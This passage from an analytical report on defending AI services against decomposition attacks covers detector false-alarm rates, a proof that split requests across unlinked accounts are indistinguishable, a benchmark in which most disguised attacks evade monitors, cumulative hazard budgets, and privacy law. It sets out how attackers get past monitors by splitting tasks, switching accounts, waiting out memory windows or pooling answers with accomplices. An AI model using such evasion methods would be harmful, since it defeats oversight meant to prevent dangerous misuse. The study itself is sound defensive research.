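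A decomposition attack resembles this case more than it resembles the usual image attack, because its questions need not look alike. If the relationship Hooda and colleagues describe also holds for text, a detector that compares wording is likely to do poorly, because the parts of a split-up task can be less alike than ordinary chemistry questions, which are similar to each other.

Attackers also lose less by disguising questions to a language model than by disguising queries to an image classifier. An altered picture's label is only indirect evidence about the picture the attacker cares about, but the answer to an innocent-sounding question can be useful in itself. That is why splitting questions up worked so well against GPT-5 in Brown and colleagues' biology tests. The attacker still has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers, and vague questions tend to get vague answers.

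The idea of adding up weak evidence carries over, but a typical decomposition attack takes only about six exchanges, and the defenses by Li, Zhang and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues typically need about 20 to 45 related queries to detect an attack.

Monitors that look for a shared purpose are designed to get more evidence from each question. Of the two described earlier, TwinGate was more robust to disguise, even when the attacker had a copy of its encoder. Changes in vocabulary hampered the other monitor, which groups sessions into clusters.

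The defender also learns from refusals if the service keeps the refused requests, as TwinGate does. But TwinGate typically gave one or two answers before its first block, which could be too late for a task that needs only two pieces.

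## Whether a history can tell misuse from ordinary use

Even a detector that no attacker could evade would flag some harmless people, and on a large service they would far outnumber the attackers. Suppose a service has a billion users and 10,000 of them, or one in 100,000, misuse it. A detector that checks everyone's history, catches all 10,000, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would still flag about a million harmless people, so only about one in a hundred of the people it flags would have misused the service.

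The flag is still informative, since it raises the chance that someone is misusing the service from one in 100,000 to one in 100. But the chance started so low that it remains low. The table shows how far the false alarm rate would have to fall.

| False alarm rate | Wrongly flagged | Rightly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
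| 0.001% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

The figure of one in 100,000 is an assumption. If misuse were ten times as common, 9% of the flags in the first row would be correct. Existing monitors wrongly flag harmless users far more often than the bottom rows assume. The cluster monitor that Brown and colleagues tested in 2026 refused something in at least 1.47% of harmless conversations, and most users have many conversations in which this could happen.

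### What a flag can justify

A service that banned everyone flagged in the first row would shut out a million harmless people to stop 10,000 misusers. Wrongly refusing a single answer does much less harm than wrongly banning someone, but a service that checks every message has many more chances to make that mistake. If 0.1% of ChatGPT's 18 billion weekly messages in 2025 had been wrongly refused, that would have been 18 million refusals a week.

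Human review is affordable but may not be accurate enough. At ten minutes per person, reviewing a million flagged people would occupy more than 90 reviewers for a year. If they cleared 99% of the harmless people and confirmed 90% of the misusers, they would ban about 10,000 harmless people and 9,000 misusers, so more than half of the bans would still be wrong. A second reviewer would help only if the two tended to make different mistakes, which is unlikely when both read the same alarming questions.

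Companies' own figures are of little use for measuring how often they misjudge users. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026) had reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%. Many wrongly banned people may never appeal, so these percentages are not false alarm rates. The ban totals don't measure hazardous misuse either, because Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban.

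Review works best when the flagged material is itself the offense. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool for detecting images of abuse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that the tool would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be right. At one company that tried the tool early, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags.

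OpenAI also limits the damage from a mistake. When someone seems to be looking for such material in ChatGPT, the company first issues a warning and pauses access for 24 hours. It closes accounts only after repeated violations.

Judging what a person will do is much harder than confirming that an image is abusive, which a reviewer can do by looking at it. OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator's account eight months before the attack. O'Leary writes that human reviewers looked at the account and OpenAI banned it, but that the reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required at the time before telling the police. DW reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police.

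OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, because someone planning violence may not mention a target, a method or a date to ChatGPT. O'Leary says the company would report the same account today. Looser criteria should catch more such cases, but they will also lead to more reports of people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell how much the new criteria affected the number of referrals.

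### One record, two explanations

These problems would shrink if better detectors kept lowering the false alarm rate, but Sun and colleagues prove that no detector can pass a certain limit when tasks are split across accounts that the service can't connect.

The proof of this limit uses the earlier example, in which three accounts ask for pieces A, B and C and belong either to one attacker or to three strangers. The requests have the same wording, order and timing in both cases. When the first request arrives, the service has the same information in both cases, so it makes the same decision. The history before the second request is then also the same, so the second decision is the same, and likewise the third. (If the service decides partly at random, the proof compares the two cases under the same random draws.) If the service answers all three requests, its records are identical whether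 it gave one attacker the full set or helped three strangers.

Further analysis of the record won't help distinguish the two worlds, because embeddings, summaries, risk scores, draft answers and the model's internal activity would be the same in both. A human reviewer who read only the record couldn't tell them apart either. The service needs evidence from outside the record, such as a payment card that connects the accounts.

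The two worlds need not be equally likely. If three requests for closely fitting pieces arrive within ten minutes, one person may well have sent them all, and Sun and colleagues let the service use such clues. The clues disappear if the attacker's requests look like those of unrelated users.

### The price of stopping one attempt

A service that can't tell the attacker from the strangers can still stop the attacker by refusing some of the strangers too. Sun and colleagues calculate the lowest price of doing this when the attacker asks for each piece only once and nothing visible separates those requests from harmless ones:

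ASR = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

- ASR, the attack success rate, is the chance that the attacker completes the least protected task.
- *B* is the average number of harmless requests for the same pieces that the service blocks.
- *D* is the number of harmless requests it would have to block to stop every attack.

*D* is the sum, over all the tasks, of the smallest count of harmless requests for any one piece of the task. The smallest count is enough because the service has to withhold only one piece of each task and can choose the piece that the fewest harmless users want.

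In an invented example, harmless users request the three pieces of one task 10, 30 and 60 times, and the two pieces of a second task 15 and 85 times. *D* is then 10 + 15 = 25, out of 200 harmless requests.

| Harmless requests blocked, on average | Share of all 200 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 92% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 25 | 12.5% | 0% |

To get the 80% in the third row, the service makes one secret random choice in advance. There is a 20% chance that it refuses every request for the two least requested pieces, and otherwise it refuses nothing. If it chose separately for each of the two tasks, an attacker satisfied with either would get at least one 96% of the time.

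When attackers and harmless users look alike, the best defense is to refuse the piece that harmless users request least often. This policy doesn't use anyone's history, and remembering past requests can't improve on it. The service only has to know which pieces belong together and roughly how often harmless users ask for each. The policy turns away few harmless users if hardly anyone has an honest use for one of the pieces, but many if all of them are common.

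### Ninety-one tasks and 11,393 harmless requests

To test actual monitors, Sun and colleagues wrote 500 programming tasks with unauthorized goals, which they ran only in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). They kept tasks that met three conditions:

- Two commercial models refused the task as a whole.
- The attacker's own model, a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that no longer refuses requests, could not complete it alone.
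- The protected service answered a separate request for each piece, and the resulting code passed its tests both piece by piece and when put together.

This left 262 tasks. The main dataset contains the 91 for which every piece, or *operation*, had at least ten matching harmless requests. Together these tasks need 365 operations, which have 11,393 matching harmless requests. Each harmless request asks for an operation in an innocent setting, and the code in the answer has to pass the same tests as the attacker's. A monitor therefore can't do well just by recognizing what a request is for.

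Sun and colleagues also rotated which request counted as the attacker's while leaving everything the monitor could observe unchanged. This precaution mattered because all the harmless versions opened with the same 162 characters, so a simple classifier based on words and letters could separate them almost perfectly from the attacker's original requests. The classifier did no better than chance after the researchers deleted this shared template.

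To count as usable, a monitor could block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary traffic, drawn from a collection of real chats. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including no defense, adapted versions of TwinGate and the cluster monitor, and a ledger given perfect information about which operation each request provides. None gave robust protection within both limits.

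The best realistic monitor that stayed within the caps judges a summary of related requests, but 97.6% of attacks still got past it on the first attempt. Three other monitors let about 94% through but exceeded the 1% cap, and the remaining four stopped no attacks. On 11 groups of tasks that the monitors had not been tuned on, the summary monitor let only 2.5% of attacks through but blocked 65% of the matched harmless requests.

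Some of this weakness comes from the software, because four of the monitors relied on a language model with only 2 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A stronger model would recognize the operations better, but the ledger with perfect knowledge shows the problem that would remain. The next table compares three versions of this ledger, which differ only in whose answers they add together. In the second row, the attacker uses a new account for every request.

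| Whose answers the ledger adds together | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0% | 22% |
| Those of each account or group the service can link | 100% | 0% |
| Those of each party that combines them | 0% | 0% |

The first ledger blocks the last piece of a set even if unrelated users asked for the other pieces. With hindsight, it could have stopped the same attacks by blocking 17% of the harmless requests, but each request has to be allowed or blocked before later ones arrive. The third ledger is only a reference point, because the operator of a real service doesn't know who combines the answers.

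The first ledger can block a tiny share of all harmless requests and still deny a large share of answers to people with an ordinary reason to ask for the listed operations, such as security engineers. In one simulation, about six requests in 10,000 concerned those operations. With that mix, a ledger that blocked a quarter of the matched harmless requests would block 0.016% of all harmless requests, but all of those refusals would fall on this group.

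### Harmless users who come back

The service can do much better if it recognizes its harmless users. Suppose all the harmless requests for an operation come from one established group, such as a company's developers, while the attacker always arrives as a newcomer. The service can then pick one operation from each task and refuse any new group's first request for it. The established group has one request refused and then gets answers as usual.

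With 91 tasks, that means refusing 91 of the 11,393 harmless requests, or 0.8%, and it stops every attacker who tries only once. If the requests are identical but every harmless user is also new, the service has to refuse 1,998 harmless requests, or 17.5%, to get the same protection.

Real users presumably fall in between. Sun and colleagues drew 800 groupings at random and applied a rule of this kind within the 1% cap. In the typical grouping, 80% of single attempts succeeded, and in nine out of ten groupings the rate was between 36% and 91%.

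A defense that stops an attacker's first attempt can fail when the attacker is able to retry. After a refusal, the attacker knows that the request failed, but the service doesn't know whether it refused an attacker or a harmless user. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed unless the service always refuses some operation the attack needs, which also denies that operation to harmless users. In a test meant to show that a defense could succeed, one monitor stopped every attack on the first attempt, but only about 1% when the attacker could try once more.

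Refusing newcomers also conflicts with privacy. Temporary chats and anonymous credentials keep the service from recognizing a returning user, so every harmless person who uses them looks new.

### Which requests belong together

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are synthetic and all concern cyber programming, so it is unclear what the results would be for biology. They also had to write the harmless requests and decide how to group them, because no public data show which accounts belong together or who combines answers. The experiments therefore show how the problem works, but not how common it is. They also don't account for the cost of new accounts, which might deter some attackers.

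Other monitors got more favorable results under different assumptions about linkage.

| Monitor | Requests it treats as related | Harmless requests in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Per-user prompt buffer (2025) | All requests from one account | Questions on hazardous subjects |
| Shared clusters (2026) | Similar activity from any account | Coding-agent and web-chat sessions |
| TwinGate (2026) | Requests with a similar purpose, from anyone | General questions and instructions |

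The prompt buffer that Brown and colleagues tested in 2025 can work if the attacker stays on one account. The other two monitors rely on similarity to link requests to one project. This was usually safe in their tests, because the harmless traffic did not deliberately include people who needed the same information as the attackers. Sun and colleagues, who built TwinGate, drew its harmless requests from general collections of instructions, so its false alarm rate of less than 0.2% mostly reflects people who wanted something unrelated.

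The findings are compatible. A shared monitor can help when few harmless people need the same pieces, or when attackers leave other traces, such as the reused tricks in the test of the cluster monitor. It fails when the pieces are in common use and the attacker's accounts look unrelated, because the service then can't link the attacker's requests without also linking requests from uninvolved people.

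### Verified identity and payment

Identity checks provide the outside evidence that the record lacks. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a short news digest, reports that from July 2026 Anthropic planned to ask some holders of personal Claude accounts for photo identification and a selfie if it suspected abuse or thought the user was too young. It adds that business customers and API users are exempt. A copy of Anthropic's help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* lists preventing abuse and enforcing the company's policies among the reasons for the checks.

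If each person could open only one account, each account's ledger would also be a ledger for one person. A lone attacker couldn't escape it by switching accounts, and the service could limit retries. But the checks enforcing this rule would have to be very reliable, because an attacker with just two accounts could divide a set of five pieces so that neither ledger contained the whole set. Asking for a payment card would stop such an attacker only if a second card were hard to get.

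Brown and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI companies could build on the identity checks banks already have to make. This might spare users from sending documents to another company. It would still exclude people without a bank account, and it would link a legal name to everything the user asks.

A service could reduce these burdens by asking for identification only after a flag, or only before it releases one of the rarer pieces of information. In the example with a billion users, about 99 of every 100 people asked for a passport after a flag would have done nothing wrong. Being asked for a passport would harm them much less than losing an account, although some of them would rather go without the answer than identify themselves.

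Identity checks also can't show that two verified people are working together, so accomplices with one account each could still pool their answers. To limit the harm, Sun and colleagues suggest restricting what people can do with the answers, for example by limiting the tools an AI agent may use or confining its code to a sandbox. This may work for an agent that runs on the company's own computers, but the company can't control what users do with a written explanation once they have read it.

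## How long the memory must last

Even if identity checks worked perfectly and every person had exactly one ledger, the limit would hold only as long as the service kept counting old answers. Counting them forever would require keeping a record of everyone forever, so most designs stop counting an answer after a set period. But a user who saved the answer still has it after that period ends.

### A renewable budget limits speed

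If a budget *B* renews every window of length *W*, then over a longer time *T* one person can receive about

total ≈ *B* × *T* / *W*

With a budget of 1.0 and a 30-day window, a user can collect hazardous help totaling about 12.2 in a year (1.0 × 365 / 30). The exact maximum is 13.0, reached by using the whole budget on day 0 and again every 30 days through day 360. After ten years the total passes 120. The budget limits how fast a user can collect hazardous help, but the total has no upper limit.

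If every budget resets on the first of the month, a user can spend 1.0 on the 31st and another 1.0 the next morning. A rolling window, in which each charge expires 30 days after its answer, prevents this, but the service then has to store the date and size of every charge instead of a single number.

For a user with a large task, the window means a delay. If each answer uses 0.3, three answers fit into the budget, so someone who needs six can take three today and three in 30 days. In general,

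wait = (number of windows needed − 1) × *W*

A task that fits into one window involves no wait at all.

### Apple's daily allowance

Apple's Mac software had a privacy budget that renewed every day, although the budget's purpose was to protect users from Apple. When a user typed an emoji or an unfamiliar word, the Mac used a form of differential privacy, adding random noise to the data before sending it. Apple did not publish the size of the budget, but Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out by taking the software apart and watching it run (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

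| Data | Privacy loss per item | Items allowed per day | Loss allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Links into apps did not yet work on the Mac, so the real maximum there was 6 a day. The loss for each item was modest by the standards of the field, but the permitted total grew by 16 every day after the user opted in, reaching 5,840 after a year. A loss of 1 lets one person's data change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 2.7. A loss of 16 allows a factor of about 9 million, so the formal guarantee meant little even after one day.

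Unused allowance also carried over. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a user types no emoji for 20 days and then types 20 in one day, two in each of ten languages. The Mac sends ten that day and ten the next. A hazard budget that carried over like this would be weaker than one that renews without carrying over, because someone could leave an account idle for a year and then use about 12 budgets in an afternoon.

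The Mac deleted each item soon after sending it but did not restore the privacy budget that item had used. This part of the design is worth adopting, because deleting the Mac's copy did not undo what Apple had learned.

### Waiting out a detector

Chen and colleagues calculated what it would take for a patient attacker to fool their image classifier from a single account without setting off the detector. They assumed the attacker knew in advance which queries the detector would flag, a large advantage over a real attacker, who would have to guess.

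If the service stores each query for *t* hours, the attacker can pause before each detection until the earlier queries expire. An attack that would otherwise cause *d* detections then takes about *d* × *t* hours. The researchers' best disguised attack caused 97 detections, so with a memory of 100 hours it would take 9,700 hours, or about 404 days, to produce one mislabeled image.

The service could instead store the last *N* queries, however old they are. An attacker can no longer get around the limit by waiting, but can still push old queries out by sending unrelated ones. With *N* = 10,000, the attack needs about 97 × 10,000 = 970,000 queries. Google then charged $1.50 per 1,000 images for a comparable service, so the cost of one mislabeled image rises from about $20 to about $1,500. This works less well for a chatbot, because many users pay a flat subscription and extra questions take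 time but no extra money.

Storage is cheap in either case. A user who sent images nonstop at Google's maximum rate would send 10.8 million in 100 hours, and storing their encodings would cost the service about $0.14 a month. But Chen and colleagues warn that keeping queries longer than necessary creates privacy risks.

Blacklight, the detector with one memory for all users, empties its store every day or two. Li and colleagues tested attackers who stopped whenever Blacklight rejected a query and resumed after the next reset. With a daily reset, the fastest attack took 1,092 days and the slowest 65,837, or about 180 years. The fastest needed 1,125 queries, so it averaged about one a day.

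The memory lasts only a day, so these delays are long mainly because an image attack needs many queries. A decomposition attack on a language model, by contrast, typically takes about six exchanges. The table compares the waits under several rules.

| Rule | Wait for 6 answers | Wait for 1,125 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer a day | 5 days | 3 years |
| Three answers every 30 days | 30 days | 31 years |
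| Three answers a year | 1 year | 374 years |
| Three answers ever | The user never gets them | The user never gets them |

A daily reset that holds off an image attack for three years would delay a six-answer task by less than a week. Chen and colleagues' 100-hour memory would do no better, because an attacker whose six questions would set off the detector once has to pause only once, for about four days. The memory window therefore has to be much longer for answers than for images. A delay of a month or a year can still be worth having, since it gives the company time to notice the account by other means.

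### What a longer window costs honest users

Suppose a nurse asks one question a week about overdoses, and each answer uses 0.1 of her budget of 1.0. A 30-day window contains at most five of these answers, so her total never exceeds 0.5. With a one-year window, the service refuses her eleventh question, ten weeks after her first.

Raising the yearly budget to 5.3 would allow a question every week, but it would also let an attacker take 17 answers worth 0.3 each in one afternoon. Combining a limit of 1.0 for any 30 days with a limit of 5.3 for any year works better. The nurse never runs out, nobody can get more than 1.0 at once, and the most anyone can collect in a year falls from 13.0 to 5.3. However, the service has to keep a year of her charges.

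Once a downloadable model gives the same help as an earlier answer, the service could stop counting that answer toward the user's limit and delete it from the record. This is a reason not to keep lifetime records, even for dangerous subjects, provided someone at the company regularly checks what downloadable models can do.

### What European law allows

Several general principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, apply to hazard budgets, although it has no rules written for them. Under *storage limitation*, a company may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. If charges count for 30 days, the company can hardly claim that it needs them for a year to enforce the limit. Under *data minimization*, it may keep only the data that the purpose requires. If a single number would do, it can't justify keeping the conversation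 for that purpose.

The company also has to tell users how long it keeps their data, or at least how it decides. A patient attacker would then know roughly how long to wait.

The European Data Protection Board's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) shows how organizations handle these duties in practice. Thirty-two of Europe's privacy regulators took part, and 764 organizations answered their questions. Some organizations had trouble setting retention periods. One took the longest period any of its activities required and applied it to all of them. An AI company would make the same mistake if it kept every user's ledger for as long as it keeps the records of banned accounts.

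People can ask a company to erase their data on any of six grounds. Four could matter for a hazard ledger:

- The company no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis.
- The person successfully objects to the company's use of the data.
- The company has used the data unlawfully.

The company still needs each entry in a user's query history until the time window for that entry closes, so the first ground would not apply before then. Consent would be a poor legal basis for keeping the history, since an attacker could withdraw it. A company would more likely rely on its *legitimate interests*, which it has to weigh against the user's interests. The user can then object for reasons specific to their situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Preventing mass casualties would presumably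 be a compelling ground, but counting mild chemistry questions might not be.

The GDPR lists five exceptions to the right to erasure: freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. A company's own safety policy is not among them. A law that required AI companies to enforce cumulative limits could bring their records of what each user has been told under the exception for legal obligations. Even then, a company should consider each erasure request individually. The European Data Protection Board reports that some organizations apply exceptions automatically.

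A company normally has a month to respond to an erasure request, so charges with a 30-day window could expire before it replied, which may settle some requests. It must still erase data without undue delay when a ground for erasure applies, so it could not wait just to let the charges expire.

Recent guidance applies the same principles to AI services in general terms. EDPS (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor's guidance for EU institutions on generative AI, emphasizes general principles and does not prescribe technical measures. AEPD (2026), from Spain's regulator, advises organizations to check, before they sign a contract, how a provider handles logs and how long it keeps data. Belgium's regulator investigated a chatbot app and, according to TechGDPR, named retention periods as a recurring concern, because chat histories can contain large amounts of sensitive data.

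The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, published draft guidelines on language models in May 2026. They explain how an existing privacy treaty applies to these systems and do not change the treaty's rules. *Council of Europe draft LLM guidelines* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, interprets them as a warning that many common design choices "sit uncomfortably with long standing data protection principles". PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* reported that a Council of Europe committee planned to adopt the guidelines in November.

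### Whether a score may outlive its chat

Users still know what they learned from a chat after deleting it, so deletion should not restore the budget. The system has to keep some record of the chat until the window ends.

AI companies already keep some information derived from chats after the chats are gone. Anthropic keeps safety scores for flagged chats, and ChatGPT's memory feature keeps information for personalization. According to OpenAI's help pages, quoted in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026), deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory created from it. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete every source that contains it, including the memory summary. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

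European regulators treat a score about someone as personal data, so the right to erasure covers the score as well as the chat. The EDPB found that some organizations responded to erasure requests by only replacing names with codes or masking part of the data, which does not count as deletion. A company that deleted a chat but kept its embedding would also struggle to defend that as erasure, since an embedding can reveal much of the text. A single-number score reveals far less, but it still needs its own purpose and deletion date.

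Two rulings involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency, suggest how courts might treat such a number. When a German court releases people from their remaining debts, a public register shows this for six months, but credit agencies kept their own copies for three years. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, held in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) that the agencies could not keep the information longer than the register did. It reasoned that the release is meant to let people take part in economic life again, and lenders were still using the record against them.

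In December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled differently on missed payments that businesses report directly to the agency. Freshfields' *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management* (2026) explains that the agency may keep these records for up to three years after the customer pays. The period falls to 18 months if the customer paid within 100 days of the report and has no other missed payments or entries in public registers. It can be shorter still in exceptional cases. Heise online's *Credit data storage* reports that the judges accepted standard periods as long as the agency considers individual circumstances.

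A hazard score resembles both kinds of record. Deleting a chat, like the debtor's release, is supposed to put the matter behind the user, and a score that survives the deletion partly defeats that purpose. But the company creates the score for a purpose that outlasts the user's interest in the text. This makes the score more like the missed payments, so keeping it for a reasonable window seems defensible if the company tells users in advance. The 18-month rule is also a useful model. A service could halve the life of a charge when the user has no others.

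People can also correct a score or add a statement to it. A toxicology student could state that her questions were for an exam, but no reviewer can check her claim if the service has deleted the text. When a user deletes text, the service could offer to keep it sealed for an appeal, and erase it if the user declines.

The GDPR generally forbids decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if a law authorizes the decision, a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but the company must then provide safeguards such as human review. The CJEU held in its SCHUFA ruling that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the score plays a determining role in whether banks grant credit.

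An outside firm that calculated hazard scores for an AI company could be in SCHUFA's position. One refused chemistry answer is probably not serious enough for the rule to apply, but losing an account that someone needs for work could be. A service that automatically refuses answers based on the ledger should therefore have a person review bans.

### A purchase limit with its own logbook

American law on cold medicine provides a working example of a cumulative limit. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, is also an ingredient of illegal methamphetamine. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 sets the budget, the windows and the records together:

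- A shop may sell one person at most 3.6 grams a day.
- A person may buy at most 9 grams from shops in any 30 days.
- The buyer shows photo identification, and the shop records the name, address, product, quantity and time of sale.
- The shop keeps each entry for at least two years.

The law also restricts other uses of the logbooks. The two-year retention period is about 24 times as long as the purchase window because investigators use the entries too. A company that followed this example would need a separate justification for keeping query histories longer than its limit requires.

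The 9-gram limit renews every 30 days, so one person can legally buy about 110 grams in a year (9 × 365 / 30). Lawmakers could choose a sensible limit because the medicine has a maximum dose. Someone who took that dose every day would use about 5.9 grams in 30 days, so 9 grams leaves honest buyers some room. Nobody knows the equivalent of a maximum dose for answers about chemistry, and a student may need a hundred times as many answers as a curious reader.

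In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) compared states that began restricting sales at different times. They estimated that the restrictions cut the number of methamphetamine labs by 36%, but found no sign that people used less of the drug. Imports from Mexico could replace what the labs had made.

The US Government Accountability Office (2013) reported in *Drug Control* that methamphetamine lab incidents fell until 2007 and then rose again. It attributed the rise mainly to a new way of making small batches and to "smurfing", in which groups of people each buy within the limit and pool their purchases. Several states linked their pharmacies' logbooks electronically, which blocked sales to individuals over the limit but did not reduce lab incidents. Incidents did fall in Oregon and Mississippi, which required a prescription.

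The electronic logbooks were a good ledger because they covered every participating shop, used official identification and refused sales on the spot. They failed against smurfing because each buyer stayed within the limit. A longer window would have helped only if it also lowered the amount each person could buy. AI services face the same two weaknesses, since users can divide their questions among accomplices, as smurfs divided purchases, or avoid the limits by using downloadable models, which play the role that imports did.

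### What to keep, and for how long

A service that wants to delete most of its records can, for example, keep the text of answers for 30 days and each user's total score for a year. It can then compare a new request with everything the user received in the past 30 days, but for older answers it has only the total score.

It can also let charges shrink gradually. If a charge halves every *h* days, the user's current total is

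total = sum of (charge × 2^(−age/*h*))

where age is the number of days since the answer. This needs very little data. The service stores one number and the time of its last update, and doesn't have to keep a dated list of charges. With a budget of 1.0 and *h* = 30, a user could collect at most about 9.4 in a year, compared with 13.0 under a 30-day rolling window. Six answers worth 0.3 each would take about 42 days instead of 30. However, the total never quite reaches zero, so the service should delete it once it falls below some small amount.

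Finally, the service can keep only flagged items and delete everything else quickly. This exposes the fewest people, and it is effective against users who keep asking openly for dangerous help.

The table shows how the three designs handle someone who collects pieces A, B and C of a dangerous set. Each piece looks harmless and uses 0.2 of a budget of 1.0.

| Design | All three pieces within a week | One piece every two months |
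|---|---|---|
| Text for 30 days, score for a year | The service has all three texts and can compare them | The total is 0.6, so the service answers |
| Charges that halve every 30 days | The total is about 0.56, so the service answers | The total is about 0.26, so the service answers |
| Flagged items only | The service has no record and answers | The service has no record and answers |

Only the first design has a chance of stopping the fast attempt, and none of the three stops the slow one. Charges that shrink over time are slightly worse here, because a user who received piece A in January still has all of it in May.

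For sets that a company can list in advance, a small permanent record would work better than a large temporary one. The company could pick the two pieces of each set that honest users request least and never give both to the same person. It would need to record only who had received one of those two pieces, and it could delete that record once a downloadable model gave the same help. Most people would never ask for either piece, so the company would keep no record of them.
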